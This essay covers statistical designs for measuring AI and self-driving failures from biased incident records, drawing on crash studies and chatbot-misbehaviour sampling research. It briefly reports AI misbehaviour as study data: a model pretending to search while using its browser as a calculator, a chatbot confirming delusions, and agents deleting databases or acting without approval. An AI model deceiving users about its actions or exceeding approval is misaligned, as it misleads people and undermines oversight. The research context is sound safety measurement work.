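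For their main analysis, Abdel-Aty and Ding used 548 crashes of automated driving systems in California. They matched each with five crashes of human-driven vehicles on the same type of road, at the same place or a similar one within five miles, and controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. They then used a regression to estimate which features distinguished the automated crashes from the human ones. The shares below come from the paper's supplement, and the unmatched odds ratios are calculated from those shares.

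| Feature of the crash | Share of automated crashes | Share of human crashes | Unmatched odds ratio | Matched odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 2.6% | 4.9% | 0.51 | 5.25 |
| Vehicle was turning | 10.8% | 10.5% | 1.03 | 1.99 |
| Rain | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Vehicle ran off the road | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.07 | 0.02 |

According to the abstract, automated vehicles crash 5.25 times as often as human drivers at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as often when turning. Science Media Centre Spain likewise told journalists in *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024) that automated vehicles have more accidents in these situations.

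The odds ratios can't support this, because every vehicle in the analysis had crashed. They show only how crashes are distributed across situations. For instance, suppose that human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in any light, and automated vehicles have 0.4 in daylight and 2.1 at dawn or dusk. If both groups drive the same share of their miles at dawn or dusk, the odds ratio is (2.1 / 0.4) / (4 / 4) = 5.25, as in the study. Yet the automated vehicles would crash about half as often per mile as human drivers at dawn or dusk, and a tenth as often in daylight. The odds ratio would also rise if automated vehicles drove a larger share of their miles at dawn or dusk.

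Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge much of this in their methods section. They write that they wanted to compare the characteristics of crashes rather than compare crashes with uneventful driving. They also write that directly comparing the two groups of vehicles isn't viable because the groups differ so much in how much they are used.

The figure of 5.25 is also an unreliable description of crash types. Only 14 of the 548 automated crashes (2.6%) happened at dawn or dusk, and the interval around 5.25 runs from 2.6 to 10.8. Before matching, the association pointed the other way. Matching can legitimately reverse an association, for example if automated vehicles mostly drive when it is fully light or fully dark. But crashes at the same time of day usually happen in similar light, so the estimate depends on the unusual matched groups in which the light differed. The regression also adjusts for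 the type and severity of the crash, which the light may affect.

The two groups also entered the data under different rules. Companies reported the automated crashes, including very minor ones, while the human crashes came mostly from the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, estimates that drivers never report about half of all crashes to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Assuming companies reported every automated crash, uneven reporting of human crashes could produce the odds ratio of 1.99 only if the police recorded turning crashes half as often as other crashes. The ratio of 5.25 would require a fivefold difference in recording at dawn and dusk. Neither seems likely, so the small numbers and the matching are bigger worries for these two results. Reporting differences matter more for minor collisions, such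 as a gentle bump from behind, which human drivers often settle between themselves.

### Crash frequency in the supplement

Abdel-Aty and Ding do calculate each group's crash rate in their supplement. Automated vehicles being tested in California had 420 crashes in 16.7 million miles from 2017 to 2022, or about 25 per million miles. The supplement gives a rate of about 0.05 per million miles for human drivers, but this looks like an arithmetic mistake, because its counts for 2019 are 187,211 crashes in 351 billion miles, or 0.53 per million.

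Even with this correction, automated vehicles would appear to crash 47 times as often as people. The comparison is meaningless because the human figures include only crashes that killed or injured someone, while the automated figures include crashes that caused only scratches. Another part of the supplement finds higher crash rates for human drivers on most types of road, but its formula divides crashes by the road's total daily traffic, so it doesn't measure how far the automated vehicles drove. The supplement repeats that a direct comparison isn't viable.

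An earlier paper, *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017), similarly found one crash per 42,017 miles for automated vehicles and one per about 500,000 miles for conventional ones. The recorded crash rate was about twelve times as high for automated vehicles, but their crashes were again reported by companies that had to include minor contacts.

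### Which contrasts survive a fairer comparison

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) tried to make crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) comparable to those involving human drivers. Like Abdel-Aty and Ding, Jang compared the mix of crash types, not the risk per mile. The human crashes came from a national sample of police reports. For the ADS crashes, Jang started with 3,773 federal filings and removed duplicates and out-of-scope cases, which left 2,450 separate crashes. Of these, 828 happened between 2021 and 2024, the years for which human data exist, and up to 576 of those 828 involved vehicles without a driver on board.

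A language model read the company's description of each crash and assigned it to one of the crash types used in the human data. Jang then kept only automated crashes that people would probably have reported to the police. One version of this filter required an injury, a tow or a deployed air bag, and another used written criteria for what a reasonable person would report. Jang accepted a difference only if it appeared under both versions, and repeated the analysis with several definitions of "towed" and "driverless".

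| Contrast between automated and human crashes | Result |
|---|---|
| Turning across another vehicle's path | Survives: 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share |
| Crashes with no other vehicle or person | Survives: 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share |
| Running into the vehicle in front | Survives: automated vehicles are seldom the ones that do the hitting |
| More crashes while reversing | Disappears when tows of the automated vehicle no longer count |
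| More sideswipes in the same direction | Reverses, from 2.2 to 0.34 times the human share |
| Fewer injuries per crash | Shrinks by about 42% when the automated vehicle has someone in it |

The results for reversing and sideswipes show how one criterion can select different kinds of crashes in two groups. A private car usually gets towed because it can't drive. A robotaxi company also tows a vehicle when a sensor stops working, even if the damage is trivial. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Counting any tow as a sign of severity therefore included minor robotaxi crashes in the comparison, and some types of crash are more likely than others to disable a sensor.

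For rear-end crashes, Jang divided the number of automated vehicles that hit the car in front by the number that were hit from behind. Among human drivers this ratio is 1, because each such crash has one car that hits and one that is hit. Among automated vehicles it was 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.23). Like the responsibility analyses of drunk driving, the method assumes that the vehicles that were hit represent those on the road. If robotaxis brake abruptly, people will run into them more often, and the ratio will be too low and make robotaxis look safer than they are. Jang argues against this because robotaxis were not unusually likely to be stationary when hit from behind. That check isn't decisive, since a car that brakes hard is often still moving on impact.

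The finding on turns across another vehicle's path is less certain than the one on single-vehicle crashes. Jang could check the language model's coding of single-vehicle crashes against other fields in the reports, and correcting its mistakes made the contrast stronger. The reports have no such field for turns across a path, so Jang used the vehicles' recorded movements to set a rough upper limit on the number of these crashes. Even at that limit, they were under-represented in most versions of the analysis, but not when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the places and conditions in which automated vehicles drive.

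The result also doesn't directly refute the odds ratio of 1.99 for turning, because Abdel-Aty and Ding included every kind of turn and matched crashes by place, while Jang singled out turns across oncoming or crossing traffic. Jang didn't test the dawn and dusk result either. Neither of the two best-known contrasts from 2024 has been confirmed, so claims that they show a weakness in automated driving need better support.

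### Waymo's crashes per mile

Researchers need mileage data to compare risks, but few companies publish it. Waymo does, and its own researchers have used it. Jang reports that Kusano and colleagues studied 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers. A later study of 56.7 million miles found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

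Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe a tension between access and independence when a company measures its own safety, because the company has the best data but also an interest in the result. They don't reject such studies, but call for open methods and independent replication.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent analysis by IIHS, combined the federal reports on automated vehicles with state databases of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. The study began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and covered nearly 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless vehicles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and periods.

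Waymo reports minor contacts that human drivers often don't, so the researchers counted only those Waymo crashes that a person would typically report to the police, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. They left the human figures as they were. The result depends partly on their judgement of which crashes a person would report. According to Jang, they rated 21.6% of the crashes as certainly or possibly reportable.

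If the rate of 1.28 covers that same 21.6%, Waymo's full rate was about 5.9 crashes per million miles. We can then work out roughly how other choices would change the result:

| Waymo crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS's selection | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| The 26.8% that Jang's criteria select | 1.6 | 4.06 | 61% lower |
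| IIHS's selection, plus all others that involved the police | 2.0 | 4.06 | 50% lower |
| All crashes, with the human rate doubled for unreported crashes | 5.9 | 8.1 | 27% lower |
| All crashes, with no adjustment | 5.9 | 4.06 | 46% higher |

Waymo looks worse only in the last row, which repeats the mistake in the early California comparisons. The row above it probably understates Waymo's advantage, because companies report some contacts so slight that few people would count them as crashes. For the advantage to disappear, people would have had to report more than two thirds of Waymo's crashes to the police. The evidence that Waymo had fewer police-reportable crashes per mile is therefore fairly strong, though the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

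Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varied by city. Carrier Management (2026) reports that its rate was 76% lower than theirs in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Results could differ in a new city. Within a city, robotaxis and average drivers may also use different roads at different hours, and regional mileage figures don't account for that difference.

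Automated vehicles had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers. If they had 68% fewer crashes overall, their share of single-vehicle crashes should be 0.15 / 0.32 = 0.47 times the human share, which is within Jang's range. Both studies use the federal reports but different human data, so their agreement modestly supports both.

Injury crashes fell by 81%, but part of this drop probably has nothing to do with driving, because robotaxis often travel between passengers with nobody inside to hurt. Jang found no occupants in 52% of driverless crashes. Among crashes above the severity threshold, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty automated vehicle, 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of human-driver crashes. Comparing only occupied vehicles is fairer, although trips with passengers may follow different routes from empty ones.

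None of these studies can show whether Waymo's vehicles cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite a rate of one death per 108 million miles in California. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about half a death over the distance in the IIHS study. The data also end in 2024, and Waymo has changed its software and expanded since then.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla publishes figures on how far its cars travel per crash when driver assistance is on. Unlike the federal reports, these figures account for how much the system is used, but a comparison with human drivers also has to account for the type of road. In the clusters that Palit and colleagues identified, the Teslas with driver assistance on were mostly on highways. Suppose that all cars have 1 crash per million miles on highways and 3 elsewhere, with or without assistance. If 90% of the miles driven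 with assistance are on highways, compared with half of the miles driven by drivers in general, the overall rates are 1.2 and 2.0 crashes per million miles. Assistance would then seem to prevent 40% of crashes, although it has no effect in this example.

The definition of a crash must also be the same for both groups. Counting only crashes with a deployed air bag for cars with assistance, but all police-reported crashes for cars without it, would make the crash rate of the assisted cars look too low. And because a human supervises a Level 2 system, a low rate would reflect the driver and the system together and wouldn't show how the car would perform alone.

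The federal reports are little help in checking such figures. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe newly released records of deaths in which one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems was reportedly on. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the description of the crash. When these fields are withheld, outsiders can count the deaths but often can't tell what the system did.

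## Which study designs give valid answers about AI failures?

Comparisons of automated and human driving became much more informative once researchers had mileage data. AI incident databases lack a similar measure of use, so an analyst might add a *control group*, a sample of uses without the failure that shows how common a factor is in the source population. Controls are useful, but they don't correct for selective recording. A valid study must also find failures in a way that doesn't depend on the factor, or select controls in a way that depends on it to the same degree.

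### Why a perfect control group is not enough

In the earlier example of 10 million hypothetical uses, the failure rate is 1% at both well-known and lesser-known companies. Failures are mostly recorded because a well-known company was involved or because the system acted without approval. The analyst takes all 6,640 recorded failures as cases and draws 10,000 successful uses at random as controls.

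| | Recorded failures | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known company | 4,320 | 2,000 |
| Lesser-known company | 2,320 | 8,000 |
| Odds of a well-known company | 1.86 | 0.25 |

The odds ratio is 1.86 / 0.25, or 7.4, although the true value is 1. This matches the earlier result from dividing recorded failures by the amount of use, because random controls are another way to estimate the amount of use. The error comes from the cases, because recording favoured failures at well-known companies. Using a million controls would still give 7.4, with slightly more precision.

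The errors would cancel only if the controls were biased in the same way as the cases. Suppose the analyst could draw controls only from uses that would have entered the records if they had failed. There are 432,000 such uses at well-known companies and 232,000 elsewhere, so the odds among the controls would also be 1.86 and the odds ratio would be 1. Nobody can identify these uses directly, but some designs come close to drawing controls this way.

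Griffith and colleagues conclude from COVID-19 research that the best way to deal with collider bias is to choose a suitable sampling strategy before collecting the data.

### Checking a random sample of uses

In the most direct design, the investigator draws a random sample from a log of all uses, checks each sampled use against the same criteria, and compares the failure rates of uses with and without the suspected risk factor. This design does not use incident reports.

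A random sample of 50,000 of the invented uses would contain about 500 failures, with 100 among the 10,000 uses at well-known companies and 400 among the 40,000 others. Both rates are 1%, so the risk ratio is 1, with a rough 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.25. Among the failures, the association between being at a well-known company and acting without approval is harder to estimate, because only about 10 of the 500 have both features. The odds ratio would be 1, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.1. The 6,640 recorded failures give a far narrower interval, from 0.08 to 0.10, but it doesn't include the true value of 1.

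At two minutes per check, a person would need about 1,700 hours to check 50,000 uses. Developers now have language models do the checking. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four of OpenAI's model releases. They sampled users' messages uniformly and had a model grade the reply to each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They found, for example, that 39 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies were hateful and 4.6 were extremist.

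They also used the samples to predict how often a new model would misbehave. They took real conversations with the previous model, had the new model write the next reply, and graded it. OpenAI's usual tests instead use prompts that have already caused misbehaviour, so comparing the two methods suggests how much selecting prompts this way reduces accuracy. In 13 cases, a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Predictions based on the random sample got the direction of the change right in 12 of these cases, and predictions based on the selected prompts did so in 7. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, replies that helped with violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 in real use, but rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the selected prompts.

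Three of the selected prompts' six misses were ties, because no model gave an extremist reply to those prompts. The tests in that category were therefore too easy as well as unrepresentative. The random sample also had large errors. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. A study of causes can avoid that problem by sampling what the released model did.

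Anthropic has also sampled its traffic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It found that 0.076% of them had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. The study also looked for milder cases and other ways a chatbot might undermine people's judgement. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

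Sharma and colleagues measured the trend over time using conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback. They found that harmful potential became more common in these conversations during 2025, but acknowledge that the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. Random samples of conversations from each quarter would have ruled out that explanation.

A study also has to be clear about its unit of use. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The first figure is seven times the second, for the same service. If one product's users send more messages than another's, which product has the higher rate could depend on whether the analyst counts users or messages.

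### How random samples go wrong

A random sample represents only the log it came from. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. People may well prefer temporary chats for sensitive subjects, so the rates might differ there.

Errors in checking matter most when failures are rare. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 replies are failures, and a grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000. It will flag about 110 of the 100,000 replies, 100 of them wrongly. If a risk factor triples the true failure rate, the grader will flag about 130, so the rate will appear to be only 1.2 times as high. Human review of every flagged reply would remove most of this error.

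Whether a failure is detected can also depend on the risk factor being studied. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a distorted belief had taken hold or affected the user's actions in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound because many users never return to say what happened. Among conversations with potential for harm, such signs were more common when the user was emotionally attached to the chatbot. Attachment may make people more vulnerable, but attached users may also be more likely to come back and tell the chatbot about their lives. If so, some of the association exists because harm to attached users is detected more often, even though the conversations were a random sample.

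Random sampling doesn't remove confounding. Srivastava and Sah suggest using rules that require a person to review decisions above some limit. If the limit is $10,000, for example, loans just below and just above it should be similar, so a sudden drop in harmful errors at the limit would measure the effect of review. But reviewers also record the errors they catch, so failures in an incident database might jump at the limit even as harm fell. Checking a random sample of loans on both sides would avoid this problem.

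### Taking more of the rare cases

Simple random sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Williams and colleagues calculate that with about 700,000 replies, they could reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred in at least 0.003% of them, or about 20 replies. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of that size. For such failures, they propose sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the uneven sampling.

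*Two-stage sampling* finds more failures by checking a larger share of the uses that an automatic screen flags. Suppose that only 1,000 of 10 million uses fail, so a random sample of 50,000 would contain about five failures. The screen flags 200,000 uses, including 900 of the failures. The investigator checks 25,000 flagged uses (one in 8) and 25,000 of the others (one in 392). The flagged uses yield about 113 failures. Counting each flagged failure 8 times and each unflagged one 392 times restores the right proportions, provided the investigator chose at random within each group and knows the two sampling rates.

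The design gives over twenty times as many failures for the same work, but the unflagged uses can make the estimate unstable. The investigator has less than a one in four chance of finding any failure among them, but finding just one raises the estimated total from about 900 to about 1,300. If that failure involves a well-known company, it also shifts the comparison between companies.

Skipping the unflagged uses would be worse, because nobody would know what the screen had missed. Sharma and colleagues screened their conversations with a small model before a larger one rated the rest. In a validation test, the screen kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. Comparisons between subjects would still be right if it missed the same share on every subject. But if it was worse at spotting a delusion in a conversation about software than in one about a marriage, the gap between those subjects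 would look too large. Checking a known fraction of the discarded conversations on each subject would show whether the share missed varied by subject.

### Cases and controls from a complete log

Some factors take a lot of work to measure. To learn whether vague instructions make AI agents fail, someone has to read each conversation and judge how vague the instructions were. If a company has already found 500 failures in a random sample of 50,000 uses, it can run a *nested case-control study*, in which someone reads only those 500 failures and, for each one, four successful uses chosen at random from the same sample.

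The reader then judges 2,500 conversations instead of 50,000, and the estimate loses very little precision. If a fifth of all instructions are vague and vagueness has no effect, the interval around an odds ratio of 1 is 0.78 to 1.28. Reading all 50,000 would only narrow it to 0.80 to 1.25. Unlike the analyst's recorded failures, these cases come from the same log as the controls, and nobody's fame affected which ones were found.

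Public data already allow studies of roughly this kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses 5,851 logged sessions in which people worked with coding agents. A language model labeled each session as successful or not, based on its complete log. The researchers preferred these labels to the dataset's original ones, which came from an older model, so the choice of model partly determines which sessions count as cases.

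For each failed session, the judge also named a primary failure mode, the one whose prevention would have helped most. One label per session suits the paper's purpose, which is to estimate how likely a system is to fail in a way that testers haven't seen yet. But an analyst who used these labels to study which failure modes occur together would find that none do, because each session gets only one. For that question, the analyst would need the other version the researchers ran, in which the judge could list several failure modes.

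The people or models who judge the factor shouldn't know which sessions failed. A reader who knows that an agent deleted a database will find the agent's instructions vaguer than they seemed beforehand. It helps to show the reader only the part of the log before anything went wrong. The study also needs equally detailed logs for successes and failures, which a company won't have if it starts keeping full records only after a complaint.

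### Severe failures that hardly anyone could miss

Without access to logs, an investigator can restrict the study to failures so severe that nearly all of them become known. If AI systems control power grids, for example, an investigator could examine every blackout that affects more than 100,000 homes and decide whether the control system caused it. The investigator could then compare the number of blackouts caused by the control system per year of operation between systems that need an operator's approval and systems that don't.

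Recording doesn't have to be complete. If at least 90% of the failures above the threshold are recorded in every group, selective recording can change a risk ratio by at most 11%. The selection bias factor for two features then lies between 0.81 and 1.23, so it could not turn an odds ratio of 1 into 0.09.

Everyone will notice a blackout, but someone must also recognise the AI's part in it. If investigators suspect the software only when no operator approved the decision, the records will include every blackout but miss many of the AI failures behind them. The severity threshold must also mean the same thing in both groups being compared. Towing did not meet this condition in Jang's crash data, because robotaxi companies towed vehicles with trivial damage.

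Studying only large blackouts leaves few cases and answers a narrower question. An approval step might prevent large blackouts but leave small ones as common as before, so a finding about large blackouts would be weak evidence about small ones. The comparison must also include the years of operation without a blackout, because comparing only the systems that had one would repeat the mistake of judging seat belts from a register of fatal crashes.

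### The same system before it failed

To find out what triggers failures, an investigator can compare each system with itself at different times. Epidemiologists call this a *case-crossover study*. Suppose an investigator has 200 recorded failures of customer-service agents and suspects that software updates triggered them. For each failure, the investigator checks whether the agent had an update in the previous 24 hours and whether it had one in the same 24-hour period a week earlier.

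Suppose 60 agents had an update only in the period just before the failure, and 20 had one only in the earlier period. The other 120 had updates in both periods or neither, so they provide no information about the effect. The odds ratio is 60 / 20, or 3. A company's fame can't distort this ratio, because each company was as famous a week before the failure as on the day it happened. The design therefore works even with an incident database whose entries come mostly from famous companies, as long as the update histories are available.

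A case-crossover design fails if the trigger affects recording. Engineers often watch a system closely after an update. If that makes them twice as likely to record a failure, an observed odds ratio of 3 corresponds to a true one of 1.5. Updates may also have become more frequent during the study, which would make the period just before the failure more likely to contain one than the earlier comparison period. Choosing a comparison period close to the failure limits this second problem.

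The comparison cannot measure the effect of features that stay the same, such as the company or the model's developer. It suits causes that come and go and act quickly. A slow decline in the quality of an agent's data would probably affect both periods and so not show up in the result.

### Cases investigated for the same reason

Doctors often study vaccines by testing everyone who comes in with the same symptoms, then comparing vaccination rates between those who have the disease and those who have something else. In this *test-negative* design, people who see a doctor readily are overrepresented in both groups, so the bias this causes cancels out.

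A hospital regulator could do the same with wrong drug doses. Staff report a wrong dose before anyone knows its cause, and an investigation then determines whether the AI system recommended it or a person mistyped it. Suppose the software of well-known and lesser-known suppliers is equally safe, but staff report 80% of the wrong doses that occur at hospitals with a well-known supplier and only 20% of those that occur at other hospitals.

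| | AI at fault | Person at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known supplier, all wrong doses | 100 | 300 |
| Lesser-known supplier, all wrong doses | 100 | 300 |
| Well-known supplier, investigated | 80 | 240 |
| Lesser-known supplier, investigated | 20 | 60 |

The well-known suppliers have four times as many confirmed AI failures as the other suppliers (80 against 20), but they also have four times as many investigated typing errors (240 against 60), so the odds ratio is (80 × 60) / (240 × 20) = 1. The typing errors serve as controls because they represent cases that would have entered the records if the AI had failed.

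This works only if typing errors are equally common whichever supplier a hospital uses. If hospitals that buy from well-known suppliers have better-trained staff, who make 150 typing errors instead of 300, the odds ratio becomes 2 and those suppliers' software looks dangerous. Staff must also report errors before they suspect a cause. If they report a wrong dose from a famous product mainly when they blame the AI, differences in reporting between suppliers no longer cancel out.

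Griffith and colleagues say that comparing people who tested positive for COVID-19 with people who tested negative is open to collider bias, because people got tested for different reasons. Health workers were often tested as a precaution, while most others were tested because they were ill. An AI regulator would make the same mistake by pooling wrong doses that staff complained about with wrong doses found in a routine audit.

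### Discovery through an unrelated event

Levitt and Porter kept only crashes in which someone in another vehicle died, so that the seat belt under study could not affect which crashes they saw. A similar study of AI would be possible if a security flaw in a common software library forced every company that uses it to review its logs from the same week. The reviewers would find mistakes by AI agents that nobody had reported. An investigator could then compare mistakes per logged task between agents that act without approval and agents that need it.

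The answer is valid if reviewers look equally hard at agents acting with and without approval. They may look harder at those acting without it, since that is an obvious place to look for trouble. The investigator also can't schedule such an event, and one week of logs may contain too few failures.

The log searches that developers began after the Hugging Face case had some of these advantages, because a failure at one company led others to search. But each developer decided whether to search and how thoroughly, and a developer that expected to find something embarrassing had a reason to search less. A regulator could remove that choice by ordering every developer to run the same search.

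### What near-miss reports add

Many proposals for better incident data include collecting near misses, which are failures that someone caught or that happened to do no harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that mandatory reporting cover them, along with failures during training, testing and internal use. It also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

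The case for including near misses is strong. They are usually far more numerous than disasters, and people can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. They also supply the cases without harm that incident databases mostly leave out. In the earlier example of lenders that use AI, the database showed harm in most cases even with human review, because it omitted nearly all the errors that reviewers caught.

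Aviation has the longest experience with such reports. NASA's confidential reporting system for American pilots and other aviation staff received 106,087 reports in 2023 and more than 2 million since 1976, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Its staff pass urgent hazards to whoever can fix them. One such alert was about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. Without needing to know how often pilots had been confused, the airport decided to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that nobody would mistake the closed area for an open one.

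The same system shows why the reports make poor statistics. A pilot who broke a rule by accident can avoid a penalty by reporting within ten days, so rule-breakers have a reason to report that other pilots lack. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, so severity also affects reporting. NASA's analysts then decide which reports to analyse in full and add to the public database. Until 1995, staff removed the make and model of the aircraft from every report, so nobody can use the earlier ones to compare aircraft.

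The FAA adds that some parts of the aviation community know less about the system or are less motivated to use it. Reporters also make mistakes. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports.

Voluntary near-miss reports on AI would have similar problems. Suppose two companies each have 100 harmful failures and 900 near misses, and all the harmful failures become public. One company encourages its staff to report and records half of its near misses, while the other records a twentieth. Harmful failures would make up 18% of the recorded failures at the first company and 69% at the second, although the two are equally safe. A regulator who treated a high number of reports as a sign of danger would also penalise the first company for encouraging its staff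 to report.

Automatic recording would help more than voluntary reports. If software logs each AI decision that a reviewer rejects, the count of rejections doesn't depend on who is willing to report. It still depends on what reviewers notice, so someone has to check a random sample of the decisions they approved.

A survey is another way to avoid relying on volunteered reports. NASA surveyed pilots from April 2001 to December 2004. The National Research Council reviewed the project and noted that federal agencies routinely use sample surveys to inform policy. But Wood (2009) reports in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* that the data from this survey should not be used to measure rates or trends in safety. Even if the people surveyed are well chosen, a survey of AI users could fail because many refuse to answer, or because they disagree about what counts as a failure.

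### What a database has to record

Most of these designs need information that current AI incident databases lack. Lin and colleagues recommend that evaluators start from the claim they want to test and work out what evidence it requires before a system goes into use, because that evidence may be impossible to recover later. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* asks developers of AI agents to keep activity logs, system documentation, and details of the tools the agents used. Investigators need these records to explain a single failure, and they also need to know how each failure was discovered if they want to compare several.

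| Field | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Dates of the failure, its discovery and its report | To tell a rise in failures from a rise in searching |
| Every route by which people learned of it, with dates | To see whether it would have come to light without the factor under study |
| Reason for the search or investigation | To compare only cases investigated for the same reason |
| Reporting rule in force, and the threshold the failure met | To keep a change in the law from looking like a change in safety |
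| Actual harm, possible harm, and what prevented it | To separate near misses from harmless errors |
| Degree of automation at the time | To study human approval, which most databases can't do now |
| Developer, deployer, model version, instructions and tools | To compare systems, and each system with itself |
| Country, language, sector and type of user | To compare failures that had similar chances of publicity |
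| Conditions shortly before the failure and at an earlier time | To look for triggers |
| One identifier per event, with links to all reports | To avoid counting a failure twice |
| How the facts were established, and which remain unknown | To keep "no human approval" apart from "nobody checked" |
| Amount of use in the same period, by factor | To calculate failure rates |
| The same details for a random sample of successful uses | To provide controls |

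The discovery field should list every route by which an incident was discovered, because the first one can be misleading. For example, a car may signal a crash before the police can call. A free-text note such as "found while investigating an earlier complaint" is often enough to show that a case doesn't belong in a particular comparison.

Volunteers who read the news can fill in some of these fields, but only the companies that run the systems have data on total use and successful cases. GovAI wants the rules to specify which data frontier developers must preserve. To allow comparisons, that data would have to cover ordinary uses as well as failures. A company that deletes its logs of successful conversations after a week can't provide controls for a failure it discovers a month later.

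## Can records that already exist be corrected?

Existing records can be corrected, but only with outside information or assumptions about how failures came to be recorded. Some methods use such an assumption to produce a corrected number. Others show how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Weighting by the recording probability

If one in five failures of a certain kind enters the database, each recorded failure of that kind can stand for five. *Inverse probability weighting* does this for every entry, counting it 1/r times, where r is the recording probability of failures with the same features. In the invented population where either feature was enough to attract attention, the weights restore the original counts:

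| Failures | Recorded | Recording probability | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known company, acts without approval | 720 | 36% | 2.8 | 2,000 |
| Well-known company, needs approval | 3,600 | 20% | 5 | 18,000 |
| Lesser-known company, acts without approval | 1,600 | 20% | 5 | 8,000 |
| Lesser-known company, needs approval | 720 | 1% | 100 | 72,000 |

The odds ratio rises from 0.09 to its true value of 1. But if the analyst estimates the smallest probability at 2% instead of 1%, the last count becomes 36,000 and the odds ratio is 0.5. An error of one percentage point in one of the 20% figures would change the odds ratio by only about 5%. The smallest probabilities therefore matter most, and they are also the hardest to estimate because hardly anyone sees the failures they describe.

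Even with correct weights, a small database gives an imprecise estimate. If this database had a hundredth as many entries, about seven would represent all the unremarkable failures at lesser-known companies, and the 95% interval around the corrected odds ratio would run from 0.3 to 3.3.

The method also doesn't work if some kind of failure has no chance of being recorded, because there is then no entry to weight. Griffith and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell from the data alone whether every kind had some chance, or whether their model of selection is right. They distinguish between samples drawn from a larger group that researchers know something about and samples with no such group. UK Biobank is the first kind, because researchers can compare volunteers who got a COVID-19 test with those who didn't. An AI incident database is the second kind, so its recording probabilities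 have to come from another source.

### A hospital study corrected with outside data

Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues (2024), in *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias*, tried this with COVID-19 patients at a London hospital trust. Among patients admitted in the first wave, Black patients seemed less likely to die than White patients, with a hazard ratio of 0.63 (interval 0.39 to 1.00) after adjustment for age, sex, deprivation and medical history. Studies of less restricted populations had found no such protection.

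The researchers took the chance of hospital admission from a published analysis of health records across England:

| | Survived | Died of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| White adults | 0.126% | 90% (assumed) |
| Black adults | 0.238% | 90% (assumed) |

Each surviving White patient therefore represented about 790 people and each surviving Black patient about 420, while each patient who died represented 1.1. The selection probabilities give a selection bias factor of 0.126 / 0.238, or 0.53, so a true odds ratio of 1 would appear as 0.53 in the hospital. After weighting, the hazard ratio was 1.06, with an interval from 0.56 to 2.00.

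The 90% was a guess, and it was too high. Official figures showed that 72% to 82% of Londoners who died of COVID-19 died in hospital. Correcting the figure hardly changed the result, because it cancels out of the selection bias factor if it is the same for both ethnic groups. The result changed much more when Learoyd and colleagues assumed that dying patients from ethnic minorities were less likely than dying White patients to have reached hospital. They had no data on this and relied on news articles about reluctance to go to hospital.

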